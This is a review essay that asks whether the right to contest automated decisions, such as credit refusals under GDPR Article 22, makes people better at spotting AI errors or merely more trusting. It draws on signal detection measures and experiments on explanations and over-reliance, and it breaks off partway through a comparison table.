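# Does the right to contest AI decisions produce calibrated reliance or only more trust?

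## What contestability means and what it is assumed to do

A decision system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions and have them changed when a challenge succeeds. The term is used mostly where software makes or shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Lawmakers and the writers of AI ethics guidelines treat contestability as a safeguard. This view often comes with the expectation that people who can understand and challenge AI decisions will come to trust good systems and resist bad ones.

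In an invented but ordinary case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan of €10,000. The bank uses a scoring model, a program that estimates how likely she is to repay based on the records of past borrowers. Her score falls below the cut-off, so the bank refuses her. She does not know that her credit file contains a default that belongs to another person with the same name.

An explanation would tell her why the bank refused, but it may not give her anything specific to check. She could look up the default if the letter named it as the factor that lowered her score most, but not if the letter mentioned only her "credit history."

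Recourse is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes software by Ustun and colleagues that lists the changes that would turn a model's refusal into an approval. If a bank refused an applicant credit because of a stranger's default, the list might tell her to pay off €3,000 of card debt. The advice could be accurate, but the refusal would still rest on the stranger's default, because recourse in this narrow sense presupposes that the original decision was correct. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, whom the same paper discusses, pointed out that assumption and reserved the word "appeal" for cases where the decision is wrong, for instance because the data behind it are faulty or incomplete. An applicant who appeals asks the bank to reopen the refusal and reverse it.

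A human reviewer is a person with the authority to overrule the score. The reviewer may examine the case when the applicant appeals or before the bank sends any letter. If the review happens before the letter, she may never learn about it. How much the review helps her depends on whether the reviewer looks at anything besides the score and the false record.

Lyons and colleagues regard contestability as broader than recourse and appeal, since it also needs a way for people to object and a process for reviewing what they object to. The legal scholar Marco Almada goes further and argues for "contestability by design", which means building systems to be open to challenge from the start, with affected people taking part in the design. This differs from recourse and appeal partly in timing. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for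 Meaningful Contestability* that both come after the decision and act only on its result. A bank that lets applicants see and correct their files before it scores them can save some of them from having to appeal.

### The applicant and the loan officer

The applicant is a decision subject, the person a decision is about. A loan officer who sees the score and decides whether to follow it is the system's user. Researchers have applied the word contestability to both, and much of the earlier work in human-computer interaction concerned expert users who could correct a system's output. Occasionally one person is both. Hirsch and colleagues worked on a system that evaluates psychotherapy sessions, and the therapists who used it were also the people it evaluated.

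The bank officer sees hundreds of scores and may learn where the model tends to go wrong. The applicant sees only her own result, but she knows better than anyone at the bank whether she ever defaulted on a loan.

Trust, reliance, acceptance and perceived fairness are also distinct outcomes. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will serve one well. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means the officer following the score. The applicant has no advice to follow, so her equivalent is acceptance, the willingness to let the refusal stand. Perceived fairness is how fair she says the decision is, based on either the process (procedural fairness) or the explanation she received (informational fairness).

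Trust in a system and reliance on it can easily differ. An officer who thinks the model is poor may follow it anyway because overriding it requires a form and a manager's signature. An applicant may let a refusal stand because she believes the bank, or because she has two jobs and no time to contest it, and a count of accepted refusals would be the same in both cases.

Calibrated reliance is narrower than any of them. An officer who has it follows the score when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Researchers can observe this only in tests that include both right and wrong scores. For an applicant, it means accepting a correct refusal and contesting a mistaken one.

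### Where the duty comes from

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such a decision, for example because a contract requires it, Article 22(3) obliges the organisation to offer human intervention and a chance "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that member states dropped that change from an early draft. They agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The original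 wording therefore still applies.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but not to an appeal, when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the article unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and until then the right probably covers few decisions. Scoring models already in use by that date will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, except for models meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

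According to Lyons and colleagues, Australia's voluntary AI ethics framework was the first of its kind to make contestability a core principle. The 2019 discussion paper said there "must be an efficient process" for challenging an algorithm that affects a person. The later version, quoted by Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020) in *Fair and Responsible AI*, says there "should be a timely process", and only when the impact is significant.

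### The assumed chain

These texts create rights and duties, but a reader has to piece together the theory of how contesting improves anyone's judgement of AI. The first part is in the OECD's 2019 principles, which call for disclosure so that people "understand AI-based outcomes and can challenge them". Lyons and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, add the next part, that a decision subject needs information to understand the decision, decide whether to contest it and have grounds for doing so.

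In the loan example, the full chain starts when the applicant understands why the bank refused her and notices that the default is not hers. She challenges the refusal, and a reviewer removes the default and reverses the decision. As errors surface and the bank corrects them, her trust and other people's come to match the quality of the system.

All of this could happen, but contestability can also raise trust much more directly. Research on procedural justice, beginning with Thibaut and Walker (1975), indicates that people see a procedure as fairer when they have a legitimate way to contest its decisions. That perception can then affect how fair they think the outcome is, whether they accept it, and how they feel about whoever made the decision. The effect can begin as soon as people are offered a way to contest, before anyone has found or corrected an error.

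In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) split the Article 22(3) right to contest automated decisions into explanations, human intervention and appeal mechanisms, and tested their effects in a crowdsourced study. Explanations and appeal mechanisms raised perceptions of informational and procedural fairness. These results show how the process seemed to people, but not whether they would have caught a mistake in it.

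Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and 60 per cent of both the correctly and the wrongly refused accept the decision. The bank then adds an explanation and an offer of appeal to its letters, and total acceptance rises from 600 to 800. If acceptance rises to 80 per cent in both groups, the number of wrongly refused applicants who challenge the bank falls from 40 to 20, so half as many errors come up for correction. If instead 780 of the 900 correctly refused applicants accept, but only 20 of the 100 wrongly refused do, 80 errors come up for correction, twice as many as before. The total acceptance figure is the same in both cases, and customer satisfaction scores might be too.

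### How each link can fail while trust rises

Understanding fails when the explanation is vague or untrue. Many models are opaque, either because the technique is complex or because the company wants to protect a trade secret. An explanation constructed after the fact may not match what the model did. Human decision-makers are also tempted to construct explanations afterwards, which is partly why officials often have to record their reasons for high-stakes decisions as they make them. The applicant cannot tell a faithful explanation from a merely fluent one, and she may feel equally well informed by either.

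Even a faithful account may not help her notice the error, since a bad rule can seem reasonable when it is stated clearly. She can spot a default that is not hers, but she cannot tell that the model underrates everybody with an irregular income, because that pattern shows only across many applicants. Yurrita and colleagues add that one person's score may depend on the scores of others, and that explanations that cover only the output can keep people from questioning anything deeper, such as where the data came from.

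The person affected then has to contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, of American states that failed to tell people that a decision existed or how to appeal it. Cost, lack of time and ignorance of their rights keep many others out of court. On social media, where moderation is partly automated, Myers West surveyed 519 users, of whom 230 had appealed. Many of those who appealed had trouble with the process. They often found no instructions, and some complained that they never got an answer. They were dissatisfied, so a broken appeals process does reduce trust in an organisation among people who try to use it. People who read the offer of an appeal but never take it up have no occasion to discover that the process is broken.

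A review can also fail less visibly if the reviewer simply confirms the refusal, which may happen when they have the same file and score and only a few minutes for each case. People tend to see an appeal as fairer when a new decision-maker hears it. That preference is sensible, but a bank can satisfy it by putting a different name on the letter, and the new reviewer may still see the stranger's default on the screen. Only the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reverse would show whether the appeals process corrects errors or is merely courteous.

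The last link, from correction to well-matched trust, is the weakest. If the applicant wins, she knows of one error and one repair. She might conclude that the bank's model is unreliable or that its safeguards work, but she would be doing so without knowing the model's error rate. Unless someone finds out how the default got into her file, the next person with a common name will have the same trouble. A good appeals process attached to a bad model ought to lower trust as reversals pile up and people hear about them. Anyone who measures success by trust would mistake this intended effect for a failure.

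### Reasons that do not depend on calibration

This does not settle whether people should be able to contest AI decisions, because most arguments for contestability don't depend on it making people better judges of software. Lyons and colleagues found 65 published submissions on the Australian government's draft framework that mentioned contesting decisions or obtaining redress. The writers agreed that contestability is meant to protect individuals, though they disagreed about what it is.

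One ground for that protection is dignity and autonomy. People should be able to respond to decisions that change their lives, and this holds for the applicant even if the refusal turns out to be correct. Another ground is legal right. The US Constitution forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process, which generally includes the ability to contest a decision, regardless of how good the person is at spotting errors.

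Accountability is another reason for contestability, and it concerns the organisation more than the person. Mulligan and Kluttz treat contestability for expert users as a way to govern a system, because professionals who can question and correct its reasoning are more likely to feel responsible for the result. Yurrita and colleagues looked at decision subjects instead, interviewing 21 people who had rented out their homes. The interviews were about a model that Amsterdam had planned, but not deployed, to estimate the probability that a reported address was an illegal holiday rental. The interviewees wanted it to be clear who was responsible for what. They also asked for help understanding a decision and for support in contesting it, including from others in the same position.

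Some challenges do not allege an error. A person may instead object to a system's purpose or to automation itself. A loan applicant could accept that her postcode helps predict default and still believe that the bank should not use it. Calibration does not account for that complaint, because it classifies outputs only as right or wrong.

Legitimacy is the least comfortable of these justifications, because an authority could benefit from an appeals process that corrects nothing. On the psychologist Tom Tyler's account, people who regard a public procedure as fair are more inclined to comply and cooperate with the authority that runs it. The argument from dignity requires that a challenge can succeed, because a bank that hears an applicant when nothing she says could change the result is only humouring her. That requirement holds whether or not contesting the decision makes her better at telling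 a good score from a bad one.

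## How calibrated reliance is told apart from more trust

Researchers can test whether contesting a decision, or reading an explanation of it, makes people better judges of AI. To do so, they need to know whether each output was right and whether the person accepted it.

Suppose a loan officer sees 100 recommendations from a scoring model, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. The results fall into four cells.

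| | AI right (80) | AI wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts | 60, correct | 10, over-reliance |
| Officer rejects | 20, under-reliance | 10, correct |

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. If an officer's reliance becomes better calibrated, both kinds of error can shrink. If she only comes to trust the AI more, she accepts more of its advice, whether right or wrong, so her under-reliance falls and her over-reliance grows.

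The same table works for loan applicants, with "lets the refusal stand" and "contests it" as the two rows. Each applicant usually gets a single decision, so researchers need data from many applicants to fill the table. They also have to establish which refusals were wrong, and that is difficult when a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Sensitivity and threshold

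Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, has a separate number for each kind of change. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI by counting the acceptance of right advice as a "hit" and the acceptance of wrong advice as a "false alarm". Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two rates:

d′ = z(acceptance rate when the AI is right) − z(acceptance rate when the AI is wrong)

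The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 75 per cent into 0.67, 90 per cent into 1.28 and 20 per cent into −0.84. An officer who accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whether that rate is 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

One can picture the officer judging how sound each recommendation looks. Correct recommendations look sounder on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity measures how far apart the groups are in her mind. Her threshold, or criterion, is how sound a recommendation must look for her to accept it. The usual formula is c = −½ × (the sum of the same two z values), and a lower c means she accepts more readily. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) treats sensitivity and the criterion as separate phenomena, because a person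 can become more or less willing to say yes without getting any better at telling the groups apart.

Three hypothetical changes to the officer's software show the difference between calibrated reliance and more trust. Change A makes her trust the model more. Change B helps her spot its mistakes. Change C, a stern warning, makes her suspicious of everything.

| | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Handled correctly (of 100) | d′ | c |
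|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 10 | 70 | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Change A | 72 | 15 | 77 | 0.61 | −0.98 |
| Change B | 72 | 4 | 88 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Warning | 35 | 4 | 51 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Under change A, the officer's correct decisions rise from 70 to 77, although her sensitivity falls slightly. The model is right four times out of five, so most of the advice she used to reject was correct. Forecasting experiments produced a similar gain when people were allowed to adjust a model's forecasts, which made them more willing to use a model that forecast better than they did. If the officer accepted everything, she would get 80 right, more than under change A. On accuracy alone, only change B justifies keeping her in the process.

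### When more trust does harm

Change A raises her acceptance of right recommendations from 75 to 90 per cent and of wrong ones from 50 to 75 per cent. If she had the same habits but a worse model, right in only 40 cases out of 100, she would accept 30 right recommendations and reject 30 wrong ones before the change, handling 60 cases correctly. After change A she would accept 36 right recommendations and reject 15 wrong ones, handling 51 correctly. Change B would instead raise the total to 84. At these acceptance rates, change A reduces the number of cases she handles correctly whenever the model is right less than 62.5 per cent of the time.

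Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general rule for people who cannot tell right from wrong advice at all. If the AI is right with probability p and the person accepts a share a of its outputs in a two-way decision, the expected share of correct decisions is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1) × a

When p is 0.8, every ten-point increase in acceptance raises accuracy by six points. When p is 0.5, greater acceptance has no effect on accuracy, and below that it lowers accuracy. The officer's break-even point is higher than 50 per cent because she already accepts most of the right recommendations, so extra trust can increase her acceptance of wrong ones by more.

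How much harm each kind of error does also matters. With the original model, change A prevents twelve wrongful rejections by the officer but adds five wrongful acceptances, so it does more harm than good if a wrongful acceptance is more than 2.4 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. That could easily be true in medicine, where a doctor who rejects a correct all-clear orders another scan, but one who accepts a false all-clear may miss a cancer.

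In a short test, a person can also appear to have good judgement through luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in seven cases out of ten, a person who accepts seven of the ten outputs at random has an 18 per cent chance of scoring higher than the AI.

Recent experiments still produce results that resemble change A. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from a multimodal AI, which draws on more than one kind of data. Explanations raised their overall "appropriate reliance" score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), and the effect of explanations on whether they followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against treating the gain as evidence that explanations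 help people tell right advice from wrong.

### Why an experiment needs both right and wrong outputs

If the researchers had shown the loan officer only correct recommendations, her acceptance would have risen from 75 to 90 per cent under both change A and change B, and they could not have told the two apart. If they had shown her only wrong ones, her acceptance would have fallen from 50 to 20 per cent both under change B and after the warning. Researchers therefore need to check what happened to acceptance of correct advice before they treat a drop in over-reliance as better judgement.

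*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment on reliance on language models in which three interventions each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

Studies of decision subjects often ask participants to read about an imagined refusal and rate how fair it is or whether they would accept it, but the story contains no fact that makes the refusal right or wrong. These studies can show whether offering an appeal makes a refusal more acceptable, but not whether it leads people to contest incorrect refusals in particular.

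Experimenters can vary whether the AI is correct without matching its error rate in real use. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, accepting outputs indiscriminately does not raise accuracy when exactly half of them are right, so an experimenter who uses such a set can be more confident that a gain in accuracy reflects judgement. Such a set is less realistic, though, and people may behave differently with a tool that is wrong half the time.

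### Measures that start from the person's own answer

The two-by-two table doesn't show why the officer accepted a correct recommendation. She may have judged it well, or it may have matched what she already thought. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore had people answer before and after they saw the advice. They calculated two rates, using only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

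Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

If the officer starts out wrong in ten cases where the model is right, and changes her mind in four, her RAIR is 40 per cent. If she starts out right in ten cases where the model is wrong, and holds firm in seven, her RSR is 70 per cent. Perfect scores on both would mean that she yields exactly when she should. More trust alone would raise RAIR and lower RSR.

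Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who had to pick out fake hotel reviews with help from a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of text classifier. The classifier was 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on half of them. One group saw only its verdicts. The other also saw coloured highlights on the words that most influenced those verdicts.

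With highlights, RAIR rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, while RSR went from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. The RSR of 71.9 per cent means that participants without highlights gave in to wrong advice 28.1 per cent of the time, and they gave in to right advice only 29.6 per cent of the time. Their high RSR therefore came mostly from stubbornness, though Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. A d′ calculated from these averages is about 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them, a faint hint of better judgement. The rise in RAIR was only just significant (p = 0.05), and people with the AI's help and the highlights did not do significantly better than they had alone.

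Asking people for their own answer first may change how they use the AI's advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict which university students would drop out, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Participants who had to commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion accepted wrong suggestions more often than those who saw it immediately. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found the opposite. Results measured with RAIR and RSR may therefore not apply to a workplace where the AI's answer is already on the screen when the officer opens the file.

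### What studies record

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Of 729 search results, 22 studies qualified. These studies recorded the following behaviours, and most recorded more than one.

| Measure | What it counts | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final decisions | 16 |
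| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice after a wrong first answer | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice | 9 |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected | 8 |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's | 8 |
| Switching | Changes to the AI's answer after a disagreement | 8 |

When people simply trust the AI more, agreement and switching rise whether or not its advice is right. Accuracy can rise too. Five of the studies that measured over-reliance did not measure under-reliance, so a fall in over-reliance could reflect either better judgement or general distrust of the AI. Readers can sometimes work out the missing under-reliance rate if they also know how accurate the AI and the final decisions were. The review does not list d′ among the measures, although it can be calculated from the acceptance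 rates for right and wrong advice.

Studies define "over-reliance" differently. Ten of the studies use it roughly as in the two-by-two table, and ten follow Schemmer and colleagues. If an officer and the AI both start out wrong and she keeps her answer, this counts as over-reliance under the table's definition, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the AI did not change her mind. Two experiments could therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

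These 22 studies are also the more careful part of the field, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy. Twenty of them tested lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis identify two gaps that matter for contestability. Few researchers have measured reliance where people can contest or change the AI's output, and few have adapted the measures to generative AI, where an answer may be partly right and people can do more than accept or reject it.

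### What trust questionnaires miss

Twenty of the 22 studies added questionnaires, mostly about topics such as confidence, trust and usefulness. Answers about trust are somewhat related to behaviour. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between reported trust and the rate of agreement with the AI, so trust accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.425, between people's answers about their willingness to rely on an AI and their actual tendency to follow it, which still leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

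Some of the gap between reported trust and reliance comes from how people judge their own knowledge. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants who felt they knew little about universities reported less trust in the AI but followed it just as much as the others did. Someone who doubts both the AI and herself may still think the AI is more likely to be right.

Trust predicts how many AI outputs people accept, but calibration depends on which ones they accept, so a better questionnaire would not solve the problem. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), 131 participants classified images, first alone and later with mock AI advice whose accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to 45 per cent partway through and then recovered. Those who reported more trust gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice, as one would expect if trust went with a lower threshold for accepting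 advice. This correlation does not show that trust caused the losses, but it gives no reason to treat a high trust score as a sign of good judgement.

### The objection from decision theory

Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance depend on how each choice turned out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this confuses bad judgement with bad luck. If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and nothing in the file shows when it will fail, the best policy for a less accurate officer is to accept every recommendation. She will then accept 20 wrong recommendations in 100, and each will be counted as over-reliance even though she had no better policy.

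Two ways of judging reliance can lead to opposite conclusions. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems that they should have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers sort the same people's errors into accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed the AI less.

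Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, whether or not the AI is right. A person can fall short of the ideal through reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and through discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

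Suppose the officer disagrees with the model in all 100 cases, and the files contain clues that sort them into two groups. In 80 cases the model is right nine times out of ten, and in the other 20 it is right only four times out of ten. An ideal officer accepts the 80 and rejects the 20, which gives 72 + 12 = 84 correct decisions. She still accepts eight wrong recommendations, but she could not have identified them from the files. Another officer also accepts 80, but picks them at random, and can expect about 68 correct decisions. Her overall level of reliance matches the ideal officer's, so the difference of 16 comes entirely from poor discrimination. Neither officer could reach the 88 correct decisions of change B unless the bank gave them new information, because the files do not contain enough evidence.

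Guo and colleagues also weight each wrong choice between sources by how much it lowers the chance of being right. Choosing the slightly less reliable of two sources therefore counts for little, whereas a simple error rate would count it as much as a serious mistake.

They applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by listening to the human. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone, whatever help the participants got.

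Another of the experiments, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations improved people's answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but found that this barely lowered their scores. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to follow. The size of that loss depends on an estimate of the ideal score, which Guo and colleagues' main method tends to set too high, but a more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusions. Changing how much participants trusted the AI overall would have barely improved their scores, because they mainly needed help recognising which of its answers to doubt.

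## Whether explanations help people find errors

Experiments give limited support to lawmakers' and designers' assumption that people who understand a decision will notice its errors. The support is mostly for errors that people can check against something they already know.

### Credit decisions with deliberate errors

A large test on decision subjects comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each of them five credit decisions, each with an explanation. Participants imagined that they were the applicant, treated the profile they saw as accurate, and either accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for every correct choice.

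The algorithm was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts applicants by a short series of questions about their finances. It correctly approved one applicant, correctly refused another, and wrongly refused three, each for a different reason. In one case, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it refused an applicant based only on a debt collection account, despite their income of £180,000 a year. In the last, it did not take into account relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

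Belton and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of explanation. Data-centred explanations listed all the data available to the algorithm, where they came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants, but left out how the algorithm used them. Features-based explanations listed only the factors the algorithm considered, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. A third kind combined elements of these two, and a fourth added the exact decision rule, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

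The first column of figures below shows results for the data-centred group. Each other column shows how many percentage points higher or lower another group scored than the data-centred group. Differences of two points or more are statistically significant.

| | Data-centred | Features-based | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
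| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on a single factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
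| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

The data-centred explanation helped people challenge faulty logic. Belton and colleagues say it impaired people's ability to spot wrong data, but "impaired" is a strong word for a two-point gap when 92 per cent of the group caught the error. The data-centred group was the comparison group, and nobody judged the decisions without an explanation, so the experiment compares four explanations with each other but does not show whether any was better or worse than none.

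More detail about how the algorithm worked made people more confident but worse at judging its decisions. The group that saw the decision rule and the data-centred group both accepted about 95 per cent of correct decisions, but the first group let 39 per cent of the wrong refusals stand, compared with 27 per cent in the second. Calculated from these averages, d′, which measures how well people tell right decisions from wrong ones, was about 1.9 in the first group and 2.3 in the second.

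Participants had also learned something about the algorithm. In the data-centred group, 67 per cent could identify the factor that mattered most to it, compared with about 84 per cent in the other groups. They had become better at understanding the algorithm's decisions but worse at noticing its errors.

Belton and colleagues hypothesize two causes. The first, the salience of errors, is that a simple mistake is harder to spot among more information. The data-centred explanation contained more data points than the others, which could account for its small disadvantage with the wrong data. The second, confirmatory information, is that people who see an algorithm's logic may check whether it was followed and forget to ask whether it was sound. For example, an applicant with a recent debt collection account may read that any such account leads to refusal. She can confirm that her refusal follows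 from the rule, and may then feel that she has checked the decision.

The effect of the decision rule fits this second account. Two of the groups differed only in whether the combined explanation included the rule. Including it reduced successful challenges from 71 to 59 per cent for the refusal based on a single factor, and from 36 to 31 per cent for the one that ignored relevant facts. Omissions from the other explanations may also have mattered, since only the data-centred kind listed data that the algorithm had not considered, which could remind people of what was missing.

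The faulty-logic cases are less clear-cut than the wrong-data case. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. Someone could reasonably think that a recent debt collection account justified refusing even a high earner, but they lost the money for that answer.

### Earlier experiments on users

Belton and colleagues compare their results with older work on people who use a model's advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a linear regression, which adds up a fixed amount for each feature of an apartment. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model appeared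 to use two features for some participants and eight for others, but its prediction for each apartment was the same.

Participants who could see how a two-feature model worked were better at guessing what it would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of an eight-feature model shown as a black box. Following the two-feature model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

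The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

Two later experiments suggest that people had missed the odd layout because they had too much to read. In one, participants estimated every price before they learned of the model, and those who then saw how it worked corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the last experiment, some participants saw a note that pointed out the apartment was unusual but didn't explain how the model worked, and the disadvantage of the transparent model almost disappeared.

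*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. In earlier experiments, explanations had made people more accurate, but the AI was so much better than the people that more trust alone would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues' 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed.

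Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words or phrases. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw only the recommendation and confidence score, and 88 per cent when they also saw the AI's explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

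On both the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations left average accuracy about the same, but raised it when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. People who saw an explanation of the AI's answer became more willing to accept its advice in general. Even explanations written by a person did not significantly raise average accuracy on the beer reviews.

Book reviews were the exception, as explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI made errors on these reviews that most people would not have made. After seeing a few obvious mistakes, participants may have learned to discount its advice, however persuasive the highlighting was.

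### Cars, tutors and fact-checks

More recent experiments have used newer explanation methods and language models, with similar results. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, published in June 2026, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to make twelve judgements about whether a used car was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from a classifier. The classifier was normally 98 per cent accurate, but the researchers altered its input data so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the classifier's prediction.

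The participants who found the AI more transparent switched to its answer more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two associations were almost equally strong (0.174 and 0.173). Matschak and colleagues argue that transparency has two opposing effects. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the result, those who found it more transparent were less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more of these switches.

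The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent the AI seemed to people. People who were already inclined to trust the AI may have called it transparent for that reason. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, and in a sample of 200, chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in seven. The experiment suggests how explanations might increase over-reliance but does not establish that they did.

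The evidence from tutoring is more direct. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which mainly meant praising effort rather than talent. Advice from a 2023 version of GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of the cases. Every participant worked under several conditions, including one that showed only the AI's verdict and one that added a written reason for it.

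Written reasons increased over-reliance, reduced under-reliance and did not significantly change accuracy. Highlighting the relevant words had no clear effect on either kind of error. The tutors rejected correct advice more often than the other participants did, and in most conditions they accepted wrong advice less often. Over-reliance here partly reflects the difficulty of the cases, since people without AI advice also answered wrongly in about 53 per cent of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong.

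In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's fact-checking verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open language model. Everyone saw how certain the model was and could check its verdicts against the two documents it had used. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the model's certainty or doubt. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

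The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used right or wrong verdicts. The figures below come from the published averages of both experiments, and d′ is calculated from those averages.

| Experiment | Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | None, verdict only | 83% | 71% | 0.41 |
| | Written reasons | 86% | 77% | 0.35 |
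| Warren and colleagues | None, verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 0.98 |
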